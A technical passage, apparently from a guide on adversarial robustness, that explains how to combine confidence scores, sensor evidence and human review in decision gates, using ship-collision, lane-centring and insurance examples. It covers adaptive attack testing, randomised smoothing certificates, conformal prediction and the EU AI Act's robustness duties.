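The calculation assumes that the attacker invents ships but never hides real ones, that the radar has a clear view of the spot, and that the sensors otherwise err independently. It also takes the camera's faint shape at face value. The 10% and the 2% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the first. With spoofing at 1%, a ship that only AIS reports has a 0.54 probability of being real, compared with 0.04 with spoofing at 50%.

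### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one measures what its signal adds to the signals already counted. For a second piece of evidence, the right ratio is

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{ship})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{no ship})}$$

Suppose the software also reads the electronic chart, which draws a symbol for every AIS report. The symbol adds no new evidence, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should not change. If the software treats the chart as a third sensor and multiplies the odds by 8.3 again, the probability that a ship reported only by AIS is real rises from 0.18 to 0.64.

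Partial overlap is harder to notice. In the ship calculation, the possibility of a joint attack raises the chance that a false AIS report comes with a false radar contact from 5% to 20%. The radar contact is still useful evidence, but it should multiply the odds by only 4.5. A developer who measured the two sensors separately on ordinary days would use 18, four times the correct figure.

Evidence of an attack can also be counted twice. A warning that somebody is spoofing AIS in the area should raise the 10% in the calculation. If the software then also lowers the finished score because of the warning, its scores for real ships will be too low.

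### Testing whether a signal adds anything

A signal can predict mistakes quite well and still be useless to a system that already has the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether this is true of a signal that AEGIS also uses: whether an image classifier keeps its answer after slight changes to the image. They made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of changes that leave the label unchanged and 1 minus the average shift in the top confidence.

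On clean images, this score was worse than plain softmax confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 across 16 combinations of network and dataset, while softmax confidence reached 0.88 with one pass through the network instead of seven.

An inequality accounts for much of the overlap. Let γ be the gap between the top two logits for the original image, and let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. To flip the label, the alteration has to close the gap between the winning class and some other class, which is possible only if

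$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

Whether a label flips therefore depends largely on γ, which the system already has, and on how far the logits move. Consistency can add information only if, for the same clean output, the logits tend to move differently when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

To check, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by γ and tested whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than chance. They also fitted a statistical model that predicts correctness from confidence and γ, and adding label stability changed its performance by 0.001. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.90, which a gate is likely to pass, label stability alone had an AUROC of 0.508.

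Consistency did add something under attack. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks with a white-box method that takes many small gradient steps, and measured how well each score told clean images from attacked ones. When the attack could alter each pixel by at most 2/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.83 and confidence had 0.37, so the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. At 8/255, the AUROCs fell to 0.73 and 0.02. A score based on how much the network's internal features moved under the same six changes did better than either, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.94.

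That attacker ignored the consistency check. When Kalita and Singh strongly rewarded the attack for keeping the wrong answer stable, the attacked images became more stable than clean ones and the AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4/255. However, the attack then changed only 6% of the answers, compared with 98% without the reward. With a weaker reward, it changed 70% of the answers and the AUROC was 0.67. This is probably the more worrying result for an operator. Kalita and Singh tried only one such objective, on four networks, and do not claim that the check is robust.

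The same procedure works for any signal. An operator can fit one model that predicts correctness from confidence alone and a second that also uses the new signal, then compare them on fresh data, separately for ordinary and attacked inputs. The fresh data should include a kind of attack that neither model has seen. On noisy images, adding consistency raised the AUROC by 0.13 when the fitting data contained labelled examples of the same noise, but by 0.002 when it contained only other kinds of corruption. On blurred images, again with only other kinds of corruption in the fitting data, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

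These results suggest using consistency to estimate the attack likelihood π, and not as further evidence that an ordinary answer is right.

### One number or several

If the only choices are to act or to call a person, and the losses depend only on whether the answer is right, a single combined number is enough, because Chow's rule needs only the probability that the answer is right.

But two inputs can have the same probability of being classified correctly for different reasons. In light fog, the camera's model may be right 86% of the time without any attack. With the accuracies assumed earlier, a clear picture with an attack likelihood of 0.1 also has a probability of 0.86. Taking another picture from closer in would help with the fog, but it might not help with a printed patch, which would appear in the new picture too. In that case, the system would do better to consult the radar.

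Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) describe the GuardAI project's C-EDL method in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*. The method makes several altered copies of an input that should all have the same label, measures how far the model's results conflict, and raises the uncertainty when the conflict is high. It produces a single number that is easy to use in a gate, but a high value could come from fog or from an attacker.

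Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) keep the numbers separate in *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats*. Their system sends images by radio in a compressed form that preserves what the receiving classifier needs. An attacker may alter the image before transmission, interfere with the radio signal, or do both. For each image, a controller chooses the transmitter's power, the bandwidth, and how many cleaning steps (from 0 to 20) a program runs on the received image. More power helps against a poor radio channel and more cleaning can remove tampering, but both use energy.

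The controller receives the classifier's confidence, computed from all N class probabilities:

$$q = 1 + \frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Confidence is 1 when one class has all the probability and 0 when every class has an equal share. The controller also receives, as separate inputs, the estimated probabilities of four situations (no attack, an altered image, radio interference, or both attacks) and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Fallahreyhani and colleagues point out that confidence may fall because of the channel, an attack or both, so confidence alone doesn't indicate which remedy to choose.

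A version of the controller trained without the attack probabilities broke the limit on severe failures, which caps the average loss in the worst tenth of runs. A version without memory of earlier images also broke it. The full controller stayed at about 80% of the limit.

The full system's classifier was right 60% of the time against the strongest alterations to the image, compared with 50% for a system that always used 15 cleaning steps. The paper estimates that the full system also used about 10% less energy. Against the strongest radio interference, it was right 52% of the time instead of 40%, but its average loss in the worst tenth of runs was 0.42, just above the limit of 0.40. The paper reports no separate results for both attacks at once.

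The evidence for keeping the numbers separate is weaker than these results may suggest. Fallahreyhani and colleagues compared their controller with one that had no attack probabilities, but not with one that received a good combined number. The two numbers also overlap, because the program that estimates the attack probabilities uses the classifier's top probability and the gap to the runner-up, along with signal strength and other features. A trained controller can learn to allow for this overlap, but an operator who multiplied the two numbers as if they were independent would count one drop in confidence twice.

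The controller also has to choose the power before it sends an image, so it relies on the confidence and attack probabilities from the previous image. In the simulation, each situation had an 85% chance of continuing to the next image. An attack that lasted only one image would end before the controller reacted.

A sensible compromise is to combine the numbers for the threshold and store them separately for the choice of fallback and for the reviewer.

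### A car that slows down when its confidence drops

Some systems change how they drive instead of only accepting or rejecting an answer. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied OpenPilot, open-source software that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The attack they considered was a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a driver but can make the software steer the car out of its lane within a second.

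OpenPilot steers along a weighted average of three lines: the left lane marking, the right lane marking and a path that the network predicts directly. The weights come from the network's confidence in each marking. As the car approached the patch, this confidence dropped sharply, so the predicted path got more weight. This was the correct response to low confidence in the markings, but the predicted path came from the same network, and the patch had bent it as well.

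When confidence drops below a threshold, Jiao and colleagues' version of the software brakes the car while it estimates the error in each point of the lane markings, partly by running the network 20 times with dropout. It then moves both markings inwards by that error. Distant points are more uncertain, so the area the car treats as safe narrows with distance into a rough triangle. The software also checks the last seven frames, about a third of a second, and uses the one with the highest confidence.

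In a driving simulator, the original software drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, enough to leave the lane. The new version, with a fairly simple change, drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91% depending on the patch. On recorded motorway images, where the car couldn't slow down, the reduction was about 67%.

However, the method depends on the attack lowering the confidence, which an attack doesn't have to do. The patch's designers had optimised it to mislead the original software, so they had no reason to keep the confidence high. In Kalita and Singh's tests, attacked images typically had higher confidence than clean ones. An attack like that would not trip the threshold, so the car would continue at full speed with the original steering.

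Choosing the most confident recent frame could help such an attacker. If the patch raised confidence in some frames and a shadow lowered it in another, the software would pick a frame the patch had corrupted. An attacker who only wants the car to brake has an easier task, since any pattern that lowers confidence will work. Jiao and colleagues' results support cautious driving as a response to low confidence, but a system also needs other triggers for it, such as a disagreement with another sensor.

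### Why a low score must not mean "ignore"

A gate usually has to decide whether to act on the model's answer. If it rejects the answer "ship ahead", there may still be a ship, and the action chosen when the probability of a ship is 0.18 should differ from the one chosen when it is zero.

Suppose that holding course costs nothing if there is no ship and 500 if there is one. Slowing down costs 2 without a ship and 10 with one, because it lowers the risk without removing it. Turning costs 50 if there is no ship and nothing if there is. The expected costs are then:

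| Probability of a ship | Hold course | Slow down | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 90 | 3.4 | 41 |
| 0.70 | 350 | 7.6 | 15 |
| 0.89 | 445 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.97 | 485 | 9.8 | 1.5 |

Calling the officer has a loss of 1, which is lower than the expected loss of any of these actions, provided the officer answers in time. Otherwise, slowing down has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the contact is real is between about 0.4% and 83%. Holding course is the best choice only below 0.4%, and a contact with an 18% probability of being real is at more than forty times that threshold.

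The best action also varies less than the probability. For a ship that only AIS reports, the probability ranges from 0.70 with no spoofing to about 0.02 if somebody spoofs every absent ship, but slowing down is the best action across that whole range. Operators who disagree about the spoofing rate may therefore still agree on what to do.

Double counting can push the probability of a real contact below the 0.4% limit. Suppose the radar sweeps the spot twice more and finds nothing, and the software treats each sweep as independent evidence. The probability falls from 18% to 2.2% and then to 0.24%, so the vessel would resume its speed. But the sweeps aren't independent, because a wooden hull that reflects weakly on the first sweep will probably reflect weakly on the next two.

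Seafarers have long followed rules with the same logic. Under the US text reproduced by FindLaw (2025), a vessel must use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision, and "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist." The rules also forbid assumptions based on scanty information, which would include assuming that the water is empty because an AIS report is missing.

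A rule published by the US Coast Guard's Navigation Center requires a vessel to slow to the lowest speed at which it can hold its course if it hears another vessel's fog signal apparently ahead or can't avoid a close encounter with a vessel ahead. If necessary, it must stop. The rule exempts a vessel only if it has established that there is no risk of collision. A related passage lists turns to avoid, such as a turn to port for most vessels ahead. A needless turn can create a new danger, which is one reason to make slowing down the default.

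### Choosing a fallback

Slowing down is useful because it is acceptable whether or not the other ship exists, and the vessel can speed up again a minute later. It also gives the sensors and the officer more time. Similarly, a bank can hold a transfer for a few hours instead of approving or refusing it, and an insurer can ask for the original of a document. Every fallback has drawbacks, however. For example, a car that brakes hard in dense traffic may cause an accident.

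A fallback also has to work without the input that is in doubt. Savva and colleagues describe a detector for drones that combines an ordinary camera with an infrared one. Where the two cameras' detections overlap by more than half, the infrared result replaces the ordinary camera's. Average precision rose from 39.9% to 53.3% on undisturbed images and from 16.2% to 20.9% on images with random noise. The gain under noise is small, and the test didn't include a deliberate attack. The rule also doesn't cover objects that only one camera detects.

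The same project has a fallback for false satellite positions, which matches the view from a vehicle's camera to satellite photographs. Matching reduced the error by more than 66% when the starting position was 8 metres off, by 50% at 10 metres and by about 20% at 15 metres. The system uses the starting position to choose which photograph to compare, so it seems unlikely to correct a spoofed position that is 500 metres off. An operator who expects large jumps in position needs a fallback that doesn't start from the false position.

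Attackers can trigger fallbacks on purpose. Somebody who broadcasts a hundred false ships a day can keep the vessel moving slowly without making it turn. Using the losses above, each false ship causes a loss of about 2, compared with 50 for a needless turn, so the fallback limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. An operator should track how often each fallback runs and which source triggers it, because a sudden rise may be the only sign of this kind of attack. The operator should respond by getting a better look at the contacts, for example with a second radar or a lookout, rather than by requiring stronger evidence before the vessel slows down.

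### When the reviewers are busy

Chow's rule gives every review the same cost, whereas *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the cost depend on how many cases are already waiting. Each referred case joins a queue for an expert, and the objective includes the costs of waiting and of the expert's time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets reviewers' accuracy vary with how much work they have already done, and sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases that go to people.

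Let R be the ordinary cost of a review, W the cost of waiting, h the share of cases the reviewer gets wrong, and C the cost of a wrong action, whoever takes it. Acting automatically is then cheaper than a review when

$$p > 1 - h - \frac{R + W}{C}$$

With C = 50, R = 1, W = 0 and h = 0, the threshold is 0.98, as before. If a backlog raises W to 3 and reviewer fatigue raises h to 4%, the threshold falls to 0.88. A score of 0.94, too low to act on in the first case, is now high enough.

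Lowering the threshold as the queue grows makes sense on cost alone, but it's dangerous in a system under attack, because an attacker can fill the queue with harmless but doubtful cases until the gate lets his real one through. A fallback, such as holding a transfer until the next day, limits the damage. If holding it costs 2 and the backlog will have cleared by then, failing to act never costs more than 2, and the threshold need not fall below 0.96 however long the queue gets.

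An operator can also put the highest-stakes cases at the front of the queue and limit how many places one sender can take. An attacker can weaken both measures by sending large claims under many names.

Reviews are also the only source of true answers for many systems. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns the right answer only for referred cases, and only after the expert has dealt with them. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the passing decisions would reveal some of the wrong answers that the gate let through. The operator should make sure this sample still gets reviewed when the queue is long, because wrong answers may well get through during a flood of cases.

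### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer who sees only an altered picture and a confidence score of 0.94 has little basis for judging the decision, because he is reading the same input as the model. A flawed argument in a support ticket may persuade him too. He needs at least one source separate from that input, such as a radar display, the customer's earlier records, or a phone number from outside the message under review.

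For the ship, the screen could show the evidence as the software used it: AIS reports a ship at this position, the radar has a clear view but shows no echo, and the camera shows a faint shape. It could also show that the vessel has already slowed down and will reach that position in four minutes. The officer could then see how the sources disagree and pick up binoculars. A single figure of 0.18 would hide all of this, and the officer might take it as permission to ignore the contact.

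If the software shows a probability, it should also show the assumption behind it, for example 0.70 if nobody is spoofing AIS here and 0.18 if one absent ship in ten is spoofed. The officer may have information about the area that the software lacks, such as a warning from another vessel an hour ago. The two numbers should still be separate when the case reaches a person, because a case referred for an unclear picture needs different checks from one referred because the input looks altered.

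The reviewer's screen should show similar cases side by side, because attackers tend to reuse successful inputs. Five claims with the same odd sentence are much easier to recognise together than scattered among two hundred others.

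## Testing the finished score against an attacker who knows it

A combined score can fail under attack even if each of its parts passed its own test. Suppose an altered picture fools the vessel's camera network half of the time, the detector misses one altered picture in ten, and one in ten attempts to fake a matching radar echo succeeds. Multiplying the three rates gives one success in 200 attempts. That might be right for an attacker who tries to fool only the network and gets past the other two checks by chance. An attacker who knows the whole system searches for a picture that fools the network and the detector together, then places a reflector to produce the matching echo. This attacker may succeed many times more often, and separate tests of the parts can't predict how often.

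Combining the parts can also create new weaknesses. If the software estimates the base rate of attacks from recent alarms, an attacker can avoid causing any for a month, and the score will then give less weight to the first one he causes. The closed formula for DFCR gave a perfect score to a forgery that failed one of the three checks, even though that check worked. None of the DFCR experiments included an attacker who targeted the final score, so they couldn't have exposed this kind of weakness.

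Tests of earlier defences missed such attackers too. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors of altered images by writing new objectives for their search. Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. They concluded that each defence needs an attack designed for it. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly found the same for confidence scores, which often withstand ready-made attacks but fail against attacks designed for them.

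### Channels and budgets

A test plan starts with a list of every input to the score that an outsider could influence. For the vessel, these include the camera, AIS, radar and satellite position. They also include inputs that take longer to influence, such as the log of verified contacts that the operator uses to estimate likelihood ratios. An attacker who broadcasts accurate AIS reports for a few months can make AIS look more reliable in that log than it will be when he starts sending false reports.

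Each channel then needs a budget, a limit on what the attacker may do there. The budgets below are examples for the vessel.

| Channel | What the attacker may do | Example budget |
|---|---|---|
| Image file | Change any colour value | 8/255 of its range |
| Camera view | Display a printed patch | 1 square metre, seen from 50 to 500 metres |
| AIS | Broadcast false reports | Three ships an hour |
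| Radar | Place floating reflectors | Two, each with the echo of a small boat |
| Satellite position | Shift the vessel's own position | 500 metres |
| Log of verified contacts | Add misleading cases | 1% of the entries |

Testers should try several sizes of each budget to find where the score starts to fail. One should be extremely large, such as freedom to replace the whole picture. If the attack still fails at that size, the attack program is probably faulty, and its low success rates at smaller budgets are weak evidence that the score can resist attack.

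### Aiming at the final score

Let S be the finished score, x the data from all the channels, and B the set of altered versions that the budgets allow. An attacker who wants a wrong action looks for

$$\max_{x' \in B} S(x') \quad \text{among inputs that get a wrong answer}$$

An attacker who knows the confidence score S can start from an input that the model gets right and change the answer, or from one that it already gets wrong and raise S. Testers should try both, continuing each search until S passes the threshold for a wrong answer or the search reaches its preset limit. To test whether an attacker can cause needless reviews, they should start from inputs that the model gets right and minimise S.

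Some parts of S may give the search no useful gradient. The output of a pass-or-fail check stays flat until it flips, as does a score that the software has clamped at 1. Kalita and Singh note that attackers get past such steps, including JPEG compression, by approximating them. A tester can replace a pass-or-fail check with a steep curve during the search and restore the real check for the final count. If no approximation works, the tester can search by sending requests and watching the results.

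The final count should use inputs in the form the real system receives. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved each attacked image as an 8-bit file before checking it, because rounding can undo a very small change. They also repeated their attack from three random starting points. Measuring the noise floor and checking that the attack hasn't changed the correct answer matter as much here as in a test of the model alone.

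A third possible goal for an attacker is to get the system switched off. Operators of safety-critical systems often monitor calibration, and they may withdraw a model whose calibration error suddenly rises. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can cause such a rise without changing any of the model's answers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changes of at most 2/255 per colour value raised one network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%. For a network trained on attacked images, the largest rise under the same limit was from 9.0% to 13.5%.

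Attacking each channel alone shows which one the score depends on most. Testers then attack several together, with changes that support each other. A false AIS report and a reflector a mile apart are two single attacks, because neither confirms the other. Six channels have 63 possible combinations. If that is too many, testers can attack each channel alone, each pair, and all six together, which is 22 combinations.

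### A fair comparison with plain confidence

A new score may let through fewer wrong actions than plain confidence simply because it lets through fewer actions. To rule this out, testers can set both thresholds on ordinary inputs so that the same share of actions passes, and keep them there during the attack. Each score also needs an attack aimed at it. The new score may block pictures made only to raise the softmax confidence, so testing both scores on those pictures favours the new one.

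The results below are hypothetical and show how a tester might report a comparison between plain camera confidence and a score that also uses a detector and AIS. Both gates pass 80% of ordinary inputs. The percentages are shares of all inputs in the test, and each pair of columns comes from a separate attack.

| Attacker's access | Channels | Wrong actions, plain confidence | Wrong actions, new score | Right answers sent to review, plain confidence | Right answers sent to review, new score |
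|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.4% | 0.3% | 15% | 15% |
| Sees only the actions | Camera | 6% | 2% | 30% | 38% |
| Sees the scores | Camera | 14% | 4% | 45% | 60% |
| Sees the scores | Camera and AIS | 14% | 11% | 45% | 71% |
| Knows everything | Camera | 35% | 9% | 70% | 82% |
| Knows everything | Camera and AIS | 35% | 31% | 70% | 90% |

In this example, the new score cuts wrong actions from 35% to 9% against a fully informed attacker who can tamper only with the camera. If the attacker can also broadcast on AIS, it cuts them only to 31%, so most of the benefit depends on the attacker lacking a radio transmitter. The new score also makes it easier to overload the reviewers, because a disagreement on any channel can hold a correct answer for review. Averaging the rows would hide both problems.

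The report should list the number of attempts next to each result. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who can try a thousand times would probably succeed. The report should therefore also include how many requests a typical successful attack took.

### What smoothing guarantees

A failed attack doesn't prove that no better one exists. For some kinds of change there is a proof, called a certificate, that covers every change up to a stated size. Randomised smoothing can provide one. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, show how far an attacker can move a smoothed confidence score. Let p be the average score for one answer over many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let ε be the length of the attacker's change, which is the square root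 of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If every individual score is between 0 and 1, the average after the attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Take p = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5. The inverse, Φ⁻¹(0.9), is 1.28, subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) happens to be 0.78 as well. Adding ε/σ instead of subtracting it gives the upper limit, which is 0.96 here.

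A gate receives only the picture that arrives, but the bound also limits what the untouched picture could have scored. If an arriving picture has a smoothed score of 0.98 for "ship", the untouched picture scored at least 0.94 for "ship". No other answer could have scored above 0.06 on the untouched picture, so the attacker can't have changed the answer. A threshold of 0.98 rules out changed answers until ε/σ reaches about 2.05. It doesn't stop a picture that the model already gets wrong with a score of 0.94, which an attacker may be able to raise to 0.98.

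The theorem makes no assumption about how the model computes its score, so an operator could also smooth a combined score, as long as the attacker can change only the image. The noise must be random and independent of the attack. The operator has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate, and it still has a small chance of being wrong. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image.

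The size of the change is a more serious limit. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes each of them by 8/255, ε is about 12. With σ = 0.5, a common setting in these experiments, ε/σ is 24 and the lower bound is practically zero. A patch that covers 1% of the picture and shifts the values there by half their range has an ε of about 19. A certificate for ε = 0.25 covers a change of only about a sixth of a brightness step if every value changes equally. Smoothing could therefore be expected to fail against an attacker who allowed for the noise, as it did in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests.

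The average alone also gives a needlessly loose bound, because it allows for the worst possible spread of scores behind that average. Suppose that half of the noisy copies score 0.8 and the other half score 1. The average is again 0.9, but no copy scores below 0.8. Kumar and colleagues' second bound uses this information. With unlimited copies and ε/σ = 0.5, it gives

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times \Phi(0 - 0.5) = 0.86$$

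instead of 0.78.

Many certificates cover only the answer, not its confidence score. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a classifier labels noisy copies of the input, and each label counts as one vote. If at least 90% of the votes would go to one answer, no change to the input shorter than 1.28σ can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a vote with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. A picture can therefore have a strong certificate for its answer and a low confidence score.

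### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

Most live systems cannot run thousands of passes through the network for each picture. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, need fewer passes because they give up the guarantee for each input. Their method, ProxC, uses unlabelled examples to tune a simple rule, such as a threshold on the model's confidence. It limits the average share of inputs that the rule approves even though an attack has changed the answer. On ImageNet, for changes up to 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the images with 2,000 passes each, while ProxC certified 56% with 51.

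In that test, the limit on approved answers changed by an attack was 5% of all inputs. If the rule approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of the approved answers could have been changed, which is too many for a gate that needs 98% of them to be right. The limit doesn't count answers that were already wrong before the attack.

ProxC's guarantee also requires the untouched input to come from the same population as the examples. Someone who submits a false insurance claim chooses the photograph and may choose one on which the rule does badly. The guarantee then no longer applies, even if they change the photograph by less than the permitted amount.

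### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. (Researchers call this probability coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of decisions that pass a gate.) The operator takes a few hundred labelled examples, notes the score the model gave the right answer in each, and finds the level that 90% of these scores reach, with a small correction for the number of examples. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score reaches this level. If the level were 0.04, the vessel's scores of 0.936 for "ship", 0.047 for "buoy" and 0.017 for "open water" would give a set of "ship" and "buoy". A gate could let the system act when the set contains one answer and call the officer when it contains more.

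Suppose a system produces sets of possible answers that contain the right one 90% of the time, and acts automatically when a set contains only one answer. The 90% is an average over all inputs and may not hold for those the system acts on. If 60% of the sets contain one answer, and these include every set that misses the right answer, one automatic action in six is wrong. The 90% also depends on new inputs resembling the examples used to calibrate the system, so even an attack too small for a person to notice can lower it.

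Robust versions allow for the attack in advance. RCP1, the method in Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, adds random noise once to each example and once to the new input. The formula for smoothing then gives the worst case. If the operator calibrates for 90%, at least 78% of the sets still contain the right answer when ε/σ is 0.5. To keep 90% under attack, he has to calibrate for 96%. That makes the sets larger, as these results for ResNet networks and a target of 90% show:

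| Largest change covered | Average set on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Average set on ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ImageNet sets with one answer | Clean ImageNet images whose set contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 14 | 13.9% | 92.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 34 | 8.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 98 | 3.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 275 | 1.2% | 99.8% |

A gate that acted only when the set held a single answer would pass about 8% of the ImageNet images at a change of 0.25. Larger networks gave smaller sets. On CIFAR-10, the sets for a change of 0.75 contain all ten classes, so they give no information. For a change that large, the method has to calibrate for 99.7%, and about 205 examples are too few to find the level that 99.7% of scores reach.

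*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) introduced a method that predates RCP1. It scores many noisy copies of each input and uses a quantile of those scores, the level that a fixed share of them reach. With a large network, this method took almost six hours to process 5,000 images with 128 copies each, while RCP1 took less than three minutes. However, RCP1's sets vary more from one draw of the noise to the next, so an attacker might send the same picture repeatedly until he gets a set with one answer. The operator could limit how often anyone can submit similar pictures. Using the same noise every time wouldn't be safe, because an attacker who knows the noise can break the guarantee.

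Some systems can avoid the limit on size. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proposes computing the score only from features that the attacker's changes do not affect. For an insurance claim, these might include the policy's start date in the insurer's own records but not the claimant's notes. The claimant then cannot change the score by what he writes, however long his notes are. The remaining features may contain much less information about the claim, and the guarantee fails if the operator is wrong about what the attacker can change.

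### Limits on calibration error

Suppose that a smoothed model gives ten answers at 0.9 and nine of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. With ε/σ = 0.5, an attacker can lower the nine right answers to 0.78 and raise the wrong one to 0.96 without changing any answer. The calibration error rises from zero to

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.78) + 0.1 \times 0.96 \approx 0.29$$

Emde and colleagues calculate worst cases of this kind for whole test sets. They give an exact formula for the worst-case Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, so it is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest.

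Calibration error is harder to bound, because the attacker can also choose how answers group into bins. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst grouping. They call the result an approximate certificate, and the true worst case may be higher. For networks on CIFAR-10, the approximate worst-case error was about 10% for changes up to 0.05. For changes up to 1.0, it ranged from 47%, for a network trained against attacks on calibration, to 56%. The calculation covers only images whose answer has its own certificate.

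In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) give a limit on the calibration error under attack for each confidence bin, without retraining the model. They add the calibration error on clean examples, an allowance for the number of examples, and the most they expect the confidence to move under attack. They estimate this last amount from the gradient of the confidence at each image. The gradient describes how the confidence changes very close to the image, and the confidence may change faster a little farther away.

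Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with a permitted change of 0.1. For vision transformers, the measured error stayed within the limit in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the calibration images, and less often when they didn't. The limit is therefore a useful warning but not a proof. It was also loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers. Part of this gap comes from the allowance for the number of examples, which is already 0.14 with 100 examples, far more than a gate with a threshold of 0.98 can tolerate. The researchers also stress that the method doesn't guarantee accuracy.

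### Right answers can still rank below wrong ones

None of these guarantees ensures that right answers keep higher scores than wrong ones. Take a right answer with a smoothed score of 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.7, and let ε/σ be 0.5 again. The attacker may be able to lower the first to 0.78 and raise the second to 0.85. Both movements are within the bound, but the order has reversed. The bound protects the order of a pair only if

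$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{right}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{wrong}}) > \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

In this example, the wrong answer's score would have to start below 0.61. A gate would need a gap like this between the scores of nearly all right and wrong answers, but ordinary scores often overlap even without an attack.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a condition that would have been enough for a score to withstand their attack, and none of their scores met it. They also note that the certified methods they cite guarantee properties other than the ranking, such as a minimum class probability or a set that contains the right answer. Limiting calibration error doesn't protect the ranking either.

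### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should ask for the complete table of results by level of access, including the row for an attacker who knows everything and reaches several channels. That row matters even if a developer objects that no real attacker knows that much, because staff leave and attackers copy models. If a defence works only while its design stays secret, the developer should say so in the documentation. The assessor also needs the budgets, the number of attempts and the attack program, so that somebody outside the development team can try to improve on the attack. Any change to the model, detector or threshold requires a new test.

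The assessor should ask which changes a certificate covers and compare the size of those changes with the budgets in the attack test. Kalita and Singh, for example, offer a certificate that an image's label will probably stay the same under the six mild changes their consistency score is based on. It held in all 84 of their runs and needs only one pass through the network, but it doesn't cover attacks. The assessor should also ask whether the live system uses as many noisy copies as the developer used in the published calculation.

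In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. It must also withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model make a mistake.

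An attack that leaves the model's answer unchanged doesn't cause a new mistake, so it doesn't quite fit that last description. The broader duty to protect outputs and performance seems to cover it, at least where the confidence score is one of the outputs. Article 15 doesn't set a pass mark or specify which attacks to test, so a provider could meet its wording with a weak test unless the assessor asks for a strong one.

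Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Marine equipment comes mainly under separate rules, so Article 15 may not apply directly to the vessel's software.
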